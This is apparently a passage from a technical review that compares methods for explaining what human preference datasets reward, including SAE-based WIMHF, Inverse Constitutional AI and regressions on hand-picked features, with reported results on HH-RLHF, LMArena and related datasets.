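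Annotators' explanations are also an imperfect standard, because they are often brief and people are poor at reporting why they chose something. If a feature influenced an annotator without their noticing, their explanation won't mention it, so a failed match doesn't prove that the feature was irrelevant. No comparable check exists for HH-RLHF, where it would be most useful.

### Testing whether better lists would close the gap

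WIMHF's gap could come from using a short list and simple embeddings. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a gap remains when researchers try much harder to put the criteria into words. Its 42 prediction tasks use 2.8 million texts from seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. The labels record what happened to each text, such as whether a conference accepted a paper, a story won votes on Reddit or a maintainer merged a piece of code.

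For each task, the researchers searched for criteria with four automated methods, including HypotheSAEs, and also used a large collection of criteria written by people. Each criterion became a short program or a question for a language model, which read the whole text and scored it. A model trained on these scores predicts the label from named criteria alone. For comparison, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the texts with the scores attached. They call the difference in AUC between the two models the articulability gap.

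A gap could simply mean that the search had missed some criteria. To estimate how much more there was to find, the researchers used capture-recapture, a method that ecologists developed to count animals they have not seen. If most of the animals in today's traps already carry a tag, few remain uncaught. In the same way, if a new round of searching mostly proposes criteria already on the list, the search is nearly complete. Let $\mu$ be the share of proposals in the last round that were new, and $G$ the AUC gained from the search. If the missing criteria are no more valuable than those already found, relative to how often the search would propose them, they can add at most

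$$G\cdot\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

For predicting which stories win votes on Reddit's writing forum, $\mu$ was 0.367 and $G$ was 0.015, which gives 0.009. Adding this to the named criteria's AUC of 0.665 gives an estimated limit of 0.674. The fine-tuned model reached 0.792.

The estimate was too low. When Spangher and colleagues added the criteria from separate runs of three published methods, the AUC for stories rose to 0.703, a gain about four times the estimated maximum. The other methods' criteria exceeded the limit on 10 of 13 tasks. The researchers also cut seven of their searches short and checked whether the later gains stayed within the estimate. Detailed results in the appendix show that they did at 18 of 30 cut-off points, mostly the later ones, although the main text gives all 30. Capture-recapture can estimate what more of the same search would find, but it is of little use for criteria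 that the search would never propose.

Spangher and colleagues responded by adding the other methods' criteria to their own before applying the estimate. The table shows the effect on five tasks. Each figure is a list's gain over guessing as a share of the fine-tuned model's gain.

| Task | Fine-tuned model's AUC | Share covered by their own criteria | Share after adding other methods' criteria and the estimate |
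|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an agency changed a rule after a comment | 0.634 | 84% | 99% |
| Votes for jokes on Reddit | 0.747 | 77% | 95% |
| Votes for stories on Reddit | 0.792 | 57% | 73% |
| Citations of academic papers | 0.884 | 40% | 69% |
| Jokes picked by a comedy show's staff | 0.732 | 13% | 34% |

The uncovered share fell from an average of 38 percent to 21 percent across the 13 tasks. On the rule-change task, the criteria from the other methods alone reached 0.644, slightly above the fine-tuned model. On other tasks, such as citations, a large gap remained.

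Conversely, the fine-tuned model's advantage could come from spurious features, such as the time of day when someone posted a story. The researchers therefore scrambled the words of the texts and looked for criteria that still predicted the label. They also looked for criteria that stopped predicting it once they held a known confounder fixed. A language model then judged whether each of these criteria measured the quality of the work or only its circumstances. To test these checks, the researchers added a footnote mark to 55 percent of popular jokes and 15 percent of the rest. The checks flagged both criteria written to detect the mark and neither of the two genuine criteria tested alongside them.

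Correcting for about 70 spurious variables lowered the fine-tuned model's AUC on stories by about 0.05, and the researchers estimate that it would level off near 0.73. The table appears to use the uncorrected AUC of 0.792, so part of the remaining gap is probably spurious. Correcting the enlarged list could lower its AUC too, so the final gap for stories is uncertain and may be quite small.

### Whether the gap is a limit of all lists

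Several results suggest that some preferences are hard to list. Using other judge models changed the criteria's AUC by at most 0.031, and more complex ways of combining the scores hardly helped. The gap also affects which stories get picked. In 73 percent of 523 groups of stories written for the same prompt, the fine-tuned model's top choice was one that readers had favoured, compared with 67 percent for the named criteria and 54 percent for a random pick.

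But an AUC gap could mean either that nobody can put the preference into words or that these methods failed to find or measure it. The gains from adding other methods' criteria show that the original lists were incomplete, and no expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study. Two people who read the texts with the largest gaps could describe what many of them shared, such as clear writing, a twist or a new idea. A language model may still struggle to score such properties, since novelty, for example, depends on what else has been written.

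Spangher and colleagues also trained an SAE on the fine-tuned model's own activations for the stories. They found 194 features that tracked what the criteria had missed, and had a language model name the 12 strongest. For 11 of the 12, the correlation between the name and the feature's activations was 0.11 or less. Adding all the named features to the list of criteria raised AUC by only 0.007. The researchers conclude that the naming step failed, so better names may exist, and they don't claim to have shown that the gap is knowledge people can't express.

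The study is not a fair test of SAE-based lists specifically. HypotheSAEs, run with its creators' software, had the lowest AUC of three published methods on 12 of 14 tasks and did worse than guessing on four. But each method was given only 2,000 labelled texts per task, and HypotheSAEs had already performed poorly with about 14,000 headlines. The results therefore probably reflect too little data more than a limit of sparse features.

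The results apply only partly to chat preferences. Most of the 42 tasks involve predicting how well a single text does among many on different subjects, so a fine-tuned model can benefit from learning which subjects do well. In a preference pair, both responses answer the same prompt, which removes much of that advantage. Spangher and colleagues also found larger gaps where more people judged the texts, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. One person usually decides a chat comparison, which would suggest a smaller gap. But WIMHF's results don't fit that pattern neatly, since its share is lower on HH-RLHF, where individual annotators chose, than on Reddit, where crowds voted.

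LMArena is the best evidence that a short list of features can be nearly enough to predict chat preferences, at least when measured by AUC against a reward model. On HH-RLHF, most of the loss comes before the SAE and may be due to missing prompts and untrained embeddings, so the result doesn't show that a short list is inadequate. One direct test would be to have people read the HH-RLHF pairs that the reward model predicts correctly and the SAE features get wrong. If readers can name the traits that decided those pairs, a language model that sees the prompt can label responses for the new traits, and a regression can test how much of the gap they close.

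## Comparison with principles proposed by a language model

A language model can propose principles from labelled pairs without an SAE, and it can also read the user's prompt. Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), the main alternative to WIMHF, tests the proposed principles on many pairs before keeping any, because a plausible reason for one choice may not hold for others.

### How Inverse Constitutional AI works

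*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-step algorithm for compressing a preference dataset into a short list of written principles, called a constitution. The aim is for a language model using these principles to reproduce as many of the recorded choices as possible.

1. A language model reads one pair and its label, and proposes several principles that would explain the choice.
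2. An embedding model turns the principles into embeddings, and a clustering algorithm groups similar ones.
3. The algorithm picks one principle at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to many pairs, and marks whether it favours response A, favours response B or isn't relevant.
5. The algorithm drops principles that don't help to reproduce the labels, and by default those relevant to less than 10 percent of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few.

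Much of the method's value comes from testing the proposed reasons. When Findeis and colleagues removed steps 4 and 5, performance dropped on every dataset they tried. One would expect this drop if many of the reasons fit the pair they were proposed for but few others.

To test whether the principles capture more than the model's own preferences, they reversed the labels of AlpacaEval, a dataset of human choices between AI responses. When asked to pick the better response without the principles, GPT-4o agreed with 27 percent of the reversed labels. With principles learned from only 65 reversed pairs, it agreed with 66 percent on new pairs. With the original labels, the principles did not improve agreement, because GPT-4o already shared most of the annotators' preferences. High agreement on an ordinary dataset is therefore weak evidence that the principles are right.

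### When each method reads the labels

HypoGeniC, a related method that works on any labelled texts, shows a language model labelled examples and has it propose hypotheses. It scores each hypothesis by how well it predicts the labels, then has the model write new ones from the examples that the current hypotheses get wrong. NLParam instead trains a small neural network to predict the labels from text embeddings, and has a language model name the network's internal dimensions.

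| Method | Source of the candidates | When the labels enter |
|---|---|---|
| ICAI | A language model reading one labelled pair at a time | Before any candidate exists |
| HypoGeniC | A language model reading labelled examples | Before any candidate exists |
| NLParam | A network trained to predict the labels | Before any candidate exists |
| HypotheSAEs | An SAE trained on the texts alone | When selecting which features to name |
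| WIMHF | An SAE trained on embedding differences alone | In the regression, after naming |

Reading the labels early focuses attention on differences that might matter, which is useful when there are only a few dozen pairs. But it misses some preferences that could be measured, and a second set of judges may need a new list of principles.

It also encourages explanations that fit one pair too closely. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) reports that ICAI's principles were often heavily tailored to the sample they came from. Because step 3 picks at random, one odd principle can then represent a group of better ones. The paper instead keeps the principle closest to the centre of each group.

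### The direct comparison on preference data

Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF with ICAI on five datasets. They ran ICAI with its authors' code and parameters and took the top ten features from each method. They counted how many of these features were statistically significant in a separate regression for each method and in a joint regression on all twenty.

| Dataset | WIMHF, separate | ICAI, separate | WIMHF, joint | ICAI, joint |
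|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 7 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Community Alignment | 9 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| HH-RLHF | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Reddit | 10 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Total, of 50 | 43 | 28 | 34 | 21 |

WIMHF's overall lead is clear but varies by dataset. In the joint regressions it has 13 more significant features, and 12 of them come from Community Alignment and Reddit. On HH-RLHF the methods are nearly tied.

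On PKU-SafeRLHF, the result of the joint regression reverses. Four of WIMHF's eight significant features lose significance when ICAI's principles are included, while all eight of ICAI's stay significant. Movva and colleagues don't explain this. One possible reason is that WIMHF had only 16 reliably named features on this dataset, the fewest of the seven datasets it studied. Another is that WIMHF's embeddings leave out the request, and whether an answer is harmful often depends on the request.

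The methods also find different kinds of features. ICAI's significant principles tend to be broad, such as answering the user's question directly and with specifics. These are useful to a developer who wants a few rules that apply to most conversations. But none of its principles for LMArena captured the voters' preference for unsafe responses or for Markdown formatting, and on Community Alignment ICAI missed the penalties for sustainability and luxury recommendations.

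### Why ICAI favours broad principles

ICAI's ranking explains part of this difference. Suppose a principle applies to a share $p$ of pairs and picks the winner in a share $a$ of those. Its correct votes minus its incorrect votes, per pair in the dataset, come to

$$p\,(2a-1).$$

WIMHF ranks features by their standardised coefficient, which is roughly $\sqrt{p}$ times the log-odds of $a$. Rarity therefore lowers a feature's rank less in WIMHF than in ICAI. The table compares the sustainability penalty with an invented broad principle.

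| Principle | Applies to | Correct when it applies | ICAI: net correct votes per 100 pairs | WIMHF: approximate coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the response that emphasises sustainability less | 13% | 67% | 4.4 | 0.26 |
| Invented broad principle | 80% | 56% | 9.6 | 0.22 |

ICAI would rank the broad principle first, and WIMHF would rank sustainability first.

The 10 percent cut-off may also explain why ICAI missed the votes against refusals. Only 8.8 percent of LMArena pairs contain an explicit refusal, so a principle about refusals could fail the cut-off even if voters followed it every time. A developer can lower the cut-off, so it is a limit of the default settings rather than of proposal methods in general. Movva and colleagues cite another method that prompts a language model and clusters its outputs, EvalTree, which found that many LMArena votes conflict with safety.

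Findeis and colleagues had found a preference very similar to the missing Markdown preference with ICAI, so neither the ranking nor the cut-off explains its absence. They generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs, half from PRISM and half from Chatbot Arena (LMArena's earlier name), and picked out possible biases by hand. A preference for numbered lists applied to 45.5 percent of 5,115 Chatbot Arena pairs and was correct on 62.3 percent of those. Its net 11 correct votes per 100 pairs is more than either principle in the table has. ICAI samples principles at random, so the principle's absence from Movva and colleagues' top ten may be due to the particular run.

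### Tests against other proposal methods

Movva, Peng and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with HypoGeniC, NLParam and BERTopic, which clusters text embeddings into topics and has a language model name them. In one set of tests, they labelled a Wikipedia article or a bill from the US Congress 1 if it belonged to any of several chosen topics, and checked whether each method could recover those topics. In the other tests, each method produced 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets (headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress), and the researchers counted how many were significant on held-out texts.

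| Method | Average F1 on planted topics | Significant hypotheses, of 60 | Time on the speeches | Cost on the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.57 | 45 | 18 minutes | $1.29 |
| BERTopic | 0.51 | 23 | 3 minutes | $0.19 |
| NLParam | 0.21 | 24 | 905 minutes | $69.92 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.17 | 20 | 575 minutes | $11.02 |

On planted topics, HypotheSAEs beat the next-best method, BERTopic, by 0.06, but BERTopic doesn't use a language model to propose hypotheses. HypotheSAEs beat HypoGeniC, which does, by 0.40. Text embeddings represent topics better than they represent anything else, so this test suits methods that start from embeddings. It is weaker evidence about traits such as tone or honesty, which matter more in preference data.

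On the headline pairs, which are closer to preference data, HypotheSAEs found 15 significant hypotheses, NLParam 5, HypoGeniC 3 and BERTopic 1. The methods differed much less in prediction, with AUCs of 0.69, 0.66, 0.65 and 0.62, respectively.

HypoGeniC predicted the star ratings of restaurant reviews slightly better than HypotheSAEs, explaining 78 percent of the variance compared with 76 percent. But its strongest hypotheses included disappointment with the overall dining experience, which nearly restates a low rating. HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, such as food poisoning and dishonest business practices, which would be more useful to a restaurant owner. Broad principles for preference data can have the same weakness. "Select the more helpful response" may predict many choices, but a developer would not learn from it what the judges found helpful.

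Jiang and colleagues found a similar contrast with SAEs trained on a language model's hidden states. They described how one model's responses differ from those of other models, without using preference labels. They took the SAE features whose frequency differed most and had a language model summarise them into at most ten hypotheses. For comparison, they had a language model propose differences from matching pairs of responses, then summarised or clustered its proposals.

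A judge model then checked every hypothesis against every response. The SAE's hypotheses described larger differences on average. When the researchers compared one model with several others, the judge also confirmed a larger share of the SAE's hypotheses, which together covered more of what was distinctive about the model. In the simpler comparisons, the two approaches did about equally well on both measures. The SAE's hypotheses were again about more specific behaviors, such as asking clarifying questions, while the language model's were about broader ones, such as flawed reasoning.

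A separate experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows that a language model's proposals can depend on the order of the data. They planted unusual combinations, such as Croatian text with many emojis, among 1,000 texts. The SAE recovered them, but a language model found them in some shuffles and missed them in others, even at temperature zero.

### Where the cost difference comes from

HypotheSAEs runs a small SAE on every text to get its features, which takes very little compute, and uses a language model only to name the selected features and check the names. HypoGeniC and NLParam have a language model apply their hypotheses to every training text, so their token use grows with the dataset. On the speeches, HypoGeniC used about 10 times as many tokens as HypotheSAEs and NLParam about 56 times as many, even though they trained on 20,000 speeches and HypotheSAEs on 114,000. Movva, Peng and colleagues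 estimate that running HypoGeniC or NLParam on 200,000 restaurant reviews would take more than $500 and 78 hours, compared with about $1 and 20 minutes for HypotheSAEs.

Jiang and colleagues report a smaller gap, with language-model baselines costing 2 to 8 times as much as the SAE approach. The gap was largest when they compared many models, because they could reuse each response's SAE features, while the baselines had to process the responses again for every comparison.

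These ratios overstate the difference for someone analysing a single preference dataset. WIMHF needs 48,000 language-model judgments to test its names, however large the dataset is. Testing 100 ICAI principles on 480 pairs takes the same number, and ICAI saves tokens by testing several principles in one call. Testing the principles on 5,000 pairs takes 500,000 judgments, which would cost about $44 at the price the HypotheSAEs guide gives for restaurant reviews. Preference pairs would cost more because they are longer, but a developer who can afford to collect 5,000 labels can usually afford to test principles on them.

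### How fair the comparisons were

The developers of the SAE methods ran all of these comparisons, and people usually know how to get the best results from their own method. Movva, Peng and colleagues made some allowance for this by giving HypoGeniC 20,000 training examples, compared with 200 in its own paper. But they used GPT-4o-mini, HypoGeniC's default, to propose its hypotheses, and the stronger GPT-4o to name the hypotheses from the SAE. The outside test by Spangher and colleagues, in which HypotheSAEs did worst of three methods on most tasks, instead put the SAE method at a disadvantage because it had too little data for an SAE.

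The comparison with ICAI also measured the two methods' features differently. Movva and colleagues used a language model's marks as the values of ICAI's principles, whereas WIMHF's values are normally the SAE's activations. The marks are coarser than the activations and, unlike them, can change when the measurement is repeated. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had the same model apply the same principles twice. When the model considered a principle relevant both times, it favoured the same response in only 80.5 percent of cases.

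In a rough model where each mark has an independent chance $e$ of pointing the wrong way, two runs disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$, which equals 0.195 when $e$ is about 0.11. Errors at that rate shrink a principle's measured effect by a factor of $1-2e$, or 0.78, so it needs about 1.6 times as many pairs to reach significance. Some of ICAI's principles may have missed significance for this reason. The comparisons on headlines, reviews and speeches avoid the problem because a language model marked the texts for every method's hypotheses.

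The number of significant features also depends on details of the analysis. For its human ratings, the WIMHF paper reports that 47 of the method's top 50 features were significant when tested together, whereas the comparison with ICAI gives 43. A method can also get a higher count by splitting one preference into several features. If judges like specific answers, one method might list "names products", "gives prices" and "lists steps" as three significant features, while another lists only "answers with specifics", which could predict just as well. An AUC for each list on the same held-out pairs would measure prediction better, but the published comparison with ICAI gives only counts.

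### What newer proposal methods can do

Clifford and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the original ICAI paper, revised the method as ICAI+. It tests each candidate principle on up to 100 pairs and drops weak ones early. If a principle is only slightly better than chance, a language model rewrites it using pairs where the principle succeeded and pairs where it failed. The minimum coverage is 2 to 4 percent of pairs, so a principle about explicit refusals could now be kept.

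They also point out that a list of principles isn't a complete decision rule. Suppose three principles apply to the outfit pair. "Answer the request directly" favours the tuxedo answer, while "be environmentally responsible" and "offer several ways to get an outfit" favour the sustainability answer. A majority vote would pick the sustainability answer, using only the most accurate principle might pick the tuxedo answer, and a language model given the list could pick either.

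Clifford and colleagues measured how often different ways of applying a list reproduced the labels on held-out pairs, across three datasets and six language models.

| Way of applying the principles | ICAI | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the list and decides | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Most accurate principle that applies | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

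With the original principles, the language model beat the majority vote by almost four points. Part of that lead probably came from the model's own preferences, which it could use to fill gaps in the list. ICAI+ nearly eliminates the lead, so its principles explain more of the choices by themselves. The decision tree does poorly because predicting the choices requires combining many weak principles, and a small tree uses only a few. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ end points to reproduce a majority vote over $d$ principles, which is 16,384 for 29 principles. A logistic regression like WIMHF's would be a natural alternative because it adds up weighted votes directly.

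Clifford and colleagues' main experiments don't include an SAE, but a rough comparison is possible. If score differences follow a normal distribution, the majority vote's 64.6 percent corresponds to an AUC of about 0.70. WIMHF's features reach 0.700 on LMArena and 0.671 on PRISM. Clifford and colleagues used both of these sources, but they also used AlpacaEval, and the two papers selected prompts differently, so the figures don't show which method predicts better. Their similarity does suggest that the large difference in significant features may not mean a large difference in prediction.

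Even with ICAI+, different language models disagreed in more than a quarter of cases about which response a principle favoured, and rewriting the principles hardly changed that. The meaning of a phrase such as "avoids moralising" depends partly on the model that applies it, and this problem also affects the names of SAE features.

*Beyond Preferences* (2026) derived principles from people's stated reasons and values, and had participants rate them alongside ICAI's. When participants saw the principles one at a time, ratings of the two sets didn't differ significantly on six of seven dimensions. The ratings show which principles people like, but they don't test how well the principles explain a dataset.

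### Proposals that don't use the labels

A language model can also propose features without seeing which text was preferred. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) uses a language model to identify how the texts in many pairs differ and which text in each pair shows more of each trait. A second call groups the answers into shared features. A statistical model then gives every text a score on every feature.

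Let $\Delta$ be the difference between two texts' scores on a feature. The model assumes that

$$\Pr(\text{feature mentioned})=\sigma\bigl(\log(2\cosh\Delta)+\gamma\bigr),\qquad \Pr(\text{first text shows more}\mid\text{mentioned})=\sigma(\Delta+\beta).$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how readily the language model mentions the feature, and $\beta$ measures its bias towards the text it sees first. With $\gamma=-2$ and $\beta=0$, the language model mentions the feature 21 percent of the time when the texts are equal on it, and is then equally likely to pick either text. When $\Delta=2$, it mentions the feature 50 percent of the time and picks the first text in 88 percent of those cases. So if the language model doesn't mention a feature, that is evidence that the texts are similar on it.

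The comparison used 200 artificial cover letters with 16 planted traits, such as years of experience. The paper's method recovered all 16. GPT-5.4 recovered 13 when it read all 200 letters at once and listed the traits directly. Scoring the letters several times didn't recover the other three, so the model had failed to notice those traits. Having several models each read a random part of the collection recovered only 12.

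The direct approach cost $0.26, compared with $3.45 for the full method. It recovered 13 of 16 traits, which is good for such a simple procedure and suggests that current models may find more in a small dataset than older comparisons indicate. However, traits clearly planted in cover letters are easier to find than real preferences.

Arnaudo and colleagues also predicted which of two replies changed a Reddit user's mind, a task much like predicting preferences. They discovered 29 features without using the outcomes, which they used only in the final regression. Predictions from these features were correct for 62.6 percent of held-out pairs, compared with 61.6 percent for text embeddings and 59.3 percent for reply length alone. Each figure has a margin of error of more than three points, so the features did about as well as the embeddings, and it is uncertain whether they did better than length.

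Their main experiments don't include an SAE either. The statistical model needs several comparisons per text, but most responses in a preference dataset appear in only one or a few pairs. To apply the method to preference data, a researcher would have to generate new comparisons between responses to different prompts.

### Combining the two approaches

The joint regressions show that the two approaches complement each other, since 55 of the 100 features were significant with both lists included, compared with 43 with WIMHF's features alone. The simplest way to combine them is to pool the two lists, have one language model mark every feature on the same held-out pairs, and fit one regression. Using marks for both lists would also remove the unequal treatment in the published comparison.

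A more targeted method is to show a language model the pairs that WIMHF's regression predicts confidently but wrongly, together with their prompts and labels. On HH-RLHF, this might produce principles such as "refuse only when the request is harmful". The new principles need testing on fresh pairs, since the model proposed them using the labels of the original ones.

SAE features can in turn make a broad principle more precise. Suppose ICAI produces the principle that judges prefer responses that address the request. Regressing the votes for that principle on WIMHF's activations would show which concrete differences it corresponds to in this dataset, such as practical suggestions or the absence of environmental advice. Including both the principle and the sustainability feature in one regression would also help explain the outfit pair. If the penalty for sustainability disappears among responses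 that address the request equally well, irrelevance is the more likely reason for the penalty.

Agreement between the methods is also evidence, because they tend to make different mistakes. ICAI found that a principle favouring neutrality over information was correct on 58 percent of relevant PRISM pairs but only 41 percent of those from Chatbot Arena. WIMHF found that PRISM's participants favoured a neutral tone and that LMArena's voters penalised cautious, noncommittal answers. The wording and samples differ, but an error in the SAE or a language model's rationalisation of individual choices would be unlikely to produce the same contrast in both studies.

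## Comparison with hand-picked features

A researcher who already suspects that judges reward some trait can use a regression on hand-picked features instead of a method that discovers traits. On HH-RLHF, one such regression predicted choices far better than WIMHF's features do.

### Measuring traits from a list

A short program can count words or list items, but judging traits such as politeness requires a person or a language model. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* used GPT-4 for this. The researchers had Claude 2 generate possible features, then merged similar ones into a list of 24, including how truthful, empathetic or funny a response is. For 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, GPT-4 read the conversation and both responses, then marked which response had more of each feature or whether the two were similar.

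The researchers put all the marks into one logistic regression, with a prior that pulls every coefficient towards zero. Having an advantage on a feature, rather than a tie, changed a response's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points. WIMHF's win-rate changes compare an advantage with a disadvantage, so the same effect would be about 12 points on its scale. Matching the user's beliefs stayed among the strongest features when the researchers dropped a sixth of the data or left out another feature, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some of these runs. Judges also favoured truthful responses when other features were equal.

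The regression picked the preferred response in 71.3 percent of 1,000 held-out pairs. A 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data reached about 72 percent. Some of the regression's accuracy probably comes from features so broad that they are almost the same as overall preference. When GPT-4 marks which response is more relevant, more informative or better written, its marks can be influenced by which response it thinks is better overall.

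People also have difficulty judging one feature of a text separately from the others. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in model outputs and another group rate the outputs from 1 to 5. As an attention check, some outputs were answers to a different request. These were off topic but no more likely to contain false statements. The first group still marked more factual errors in them, even though the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request.

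In a Lasso regression of the ratings on the errors, refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings most, and factual errors lowered them much less. Part of that difference may come from measurement noise, which shrinks a coefficient. Crowdworkers agreed with each other much more about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64). Four kinds of error, including harmful content, had coefficients of zero, but they occurred in fewer than 1 percent of outputs, so the data provide little evidence of whether people minded them.

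Hosking and colleagues then used hidden instructions to change the tone of the outputs and checked a sample for errors themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors more often when the tone was assertive. They also reported more factual errors in hesitant outputs than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the hesitant outputs. A regression that relies on crowdworkers' marks for factuality will therefore attribute some of the effect of tone to factuality.

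### Length and style control

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* cites findings by Singhal and colleagues and by Dubois and colleagues that preference models and automatic judges favour longer responses. How strongly people favour them depends on the dataset. In PRISM, a response one standard deviation longer than the others received 5.56 more points on a 100-point scale, with other measured features held fixed. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that chosen responses in HH-RLHF were only 2.9 words longer on average than rejected ones.

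LMArena uses a regression on hand-picked features to correct its rankings. The ordinary ranking is a Bradley–Terry model with one strength $\theta$ per chatbot. Style control, which LMArena introduced in 2024, adds terms for length and for the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists:

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma\Bigl(\theta_A-\theta_B+\sum_k \gamma_k x_k\Bigr),\qquad x_k=\frac{f_{k,A}-f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A}+f_{k,B}}.$$

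Here $f_{k,A}$ is the amount of style feature $k$ in response A. LMArena standardises each $x_k$ before fitting. If A has 300 tokens and B has 200, $x$ for length is 0.2 before standardising. The ranking uses only $\theta$, so a chatbot no longer ranks higher merely because voters like long or heavily formatted answers. LMArena made the style-controlled ranking its default in 2025.

The correction covers only the traits on its list, which does not include refusals, although WIMHF found a larger win-rate change for refusing than for Markdown formatting.

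### Agreement with the user, measured again

The definition of a hand-picked feature can depend on the prompt. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong or the claim needs qualification. Their language-model grader first classifies each of the user's claims, for example as valid, invalid or contested, and then scores the response from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. It matched the majority judgment of three researchers on 92 percent of 299 test items.

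They applied the grader to conversations that contained at least one claim. The last column below leaves out pairs in which the two responses were equally agreeable, just as WIMHF leaves out pairs on which a feature is inactive.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference | Difference without equal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +18 |
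| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +18 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference weak, which is true over a whole dataset. But when the responses differ, the effect in the first two datasets is about as large as the preference for Markdown in LMArena. These comparisons don't control for length, so some of the effect may come from longer answers.

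When the pairs are split by whether the user's claim is valid, the difference on HH-RLHF is +14.5 points for valid factual claims and only +3.4 for invalid moral or interpersonal ones. Community Alignment's annotators slightly penalised agreement with invalid moral claims (−2.3), while Chatbot Arena's voters rewarded it even more than agreement with valid factual claims (+23.4 against +14.2). The earlier finding that judges reward agreement therefore still holds, but only Chatbot Arena provides strong evidence that they reward it when it is harmful. WIMHF could not have separated valid from invalid claims, because its embeddings leave out the user's claim.

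### Clear definitions can miss their target

A precise formula may still measure the wrong thing. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* computed 12 features for 29,347 PRISM responses with programs. Seven of the features were meant to match attributes that participants had rated for importance in a survey. For "factual and informative", the program counted numbers and capitalised words. If the formulas worked, participants who cared more about an attribute should have shown a stronger preference for responses that scored high on its formula.

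On average, a rise of one standard deviation in the importance people gave an attribute increased the weight on its formula by only 0.08 rating points, which is within the margin of error. When the researchers instead measured each attribute by how other participants perceived the model that wrote the response, the figure rose to 0.93. People's stated priorities therefore had some connection with their ratings, but most of the formulas failed to capture what people meant. For example, the count of numbers and capitalised words had almost no association with how factual a response seemed, while length had a clear one. Hand-picked features, like SAE features, can have misleading names, so it is useful to check both against readers' judgments.

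The study also shows that a regression's accuracy can come partly from information other than the listed features. Its pooled regression ordered 65.8 percent of held-out response pairs correctly, but it used the identity of the model that wrote each response as well as the features. In later turns, where both responses came from the same model, the feature weights picked the preferred one only 54.8 percent of the time. Losing the model's identity isn't the only reason for the drop, since responses from the same model are also more alike.

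### Predicting choices on HH-RLHF

Hand-picked features and WIMHF differ most on the HH-RLHF dataset. The published results use different measures, so the last column converts AUCs to accuracies by assuming that score differences follow a normal distribution.

| Method | Pairs | Reads the prompt | Published result | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 listed features, marked by GPT-4 | Helpfulness part | Yes | 71.3% accuracy | 71% |
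| WIMHF's SAE features | Training set without objective questions | No | AUC 0.587 | 56% |
| WIMHF's comparison reward model | Training set without objective questions | Yes | AUC 0.789 | 71% |
| Oprea and Bâra's best text model | Whole dataset | Yes | 72% accuracy | 72% |
| The same model with four added features | Whole dataset | Yes | 83% accuracy | 83% |

The 15-point gap between the listed features and the SAE features is too large to dismiss, but the way the features were chosen doesn't explain all of it. GPT-4 read the prompt and compared the full texts, whereas WIMHF used fixed embeddings of the responses. The helpfulness part may also be easier to fit with a single set of weights, because refusing is a fault in most of its conversations but often a virtue in the harmlessness part. A fairer comparison would have one language model read the prompts and mark both WIMHF's named features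 and the 24 listed ones on the same pairs.

The 83 percent in the last row should be treated with caution. Oprea and Bâra added response length, a toxicity score, a refusal indicator and the similarity between prompt and response to neural networks that already read the text. The gain is surprising because none of the four features separates chosen from rejected responses well by itself. They suggest that combinations of features carry the signal, which is possible, but they don't identify the combinations. Their refusal indicator was positive for about 72 percent of both chosen and rejected responses, far more than could plausibly be refusals. The paper's samples of "chosen" and "rejected" text contain whole conversations, so the indicator may have picked up turns that both versions share. Even if the gain holds up, it is weak evidence of how well the four features would do without the neural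 network.

People also make lists of features to find out what the labels reward, not just to predict them. None of the lists in these studies includes sustainability, so none could have found the 34-point penalty that WIMHF found for it in Community Alignment. The list of 24 also leaves out refusing, which a language model and a team of researchers might have been expected to think of.

### Known and unknown concepts

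Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that this is the right division of labour. All five also wrote the HypotheSAEs paper, so they have a stake in the answer. They are responding to disappointing results that led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give SAE research a lower priority. In those tests, researchers named a concept in advance and used an SAE to detect it or to make a model write about it, whereas in the successful applications, researchers used the SAE to find the concept. A concept counts as unknown if the researcher doesn't know beforehand that it answers the question, even if the concept itself is familiar, such as surprise in a headline.

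Their explanation for the failures at detection is that an SAE's activations are computed from the original representation, so the activations can't contain more information about a concept than it does. They usually contain less, because the reconstruction is imperfect. A classifier trained on the original representation therefore has at least as much information to use. But when nobody has named the concept, there is nothing to train that classifier on, so a list of readable candidates becomes valuable.

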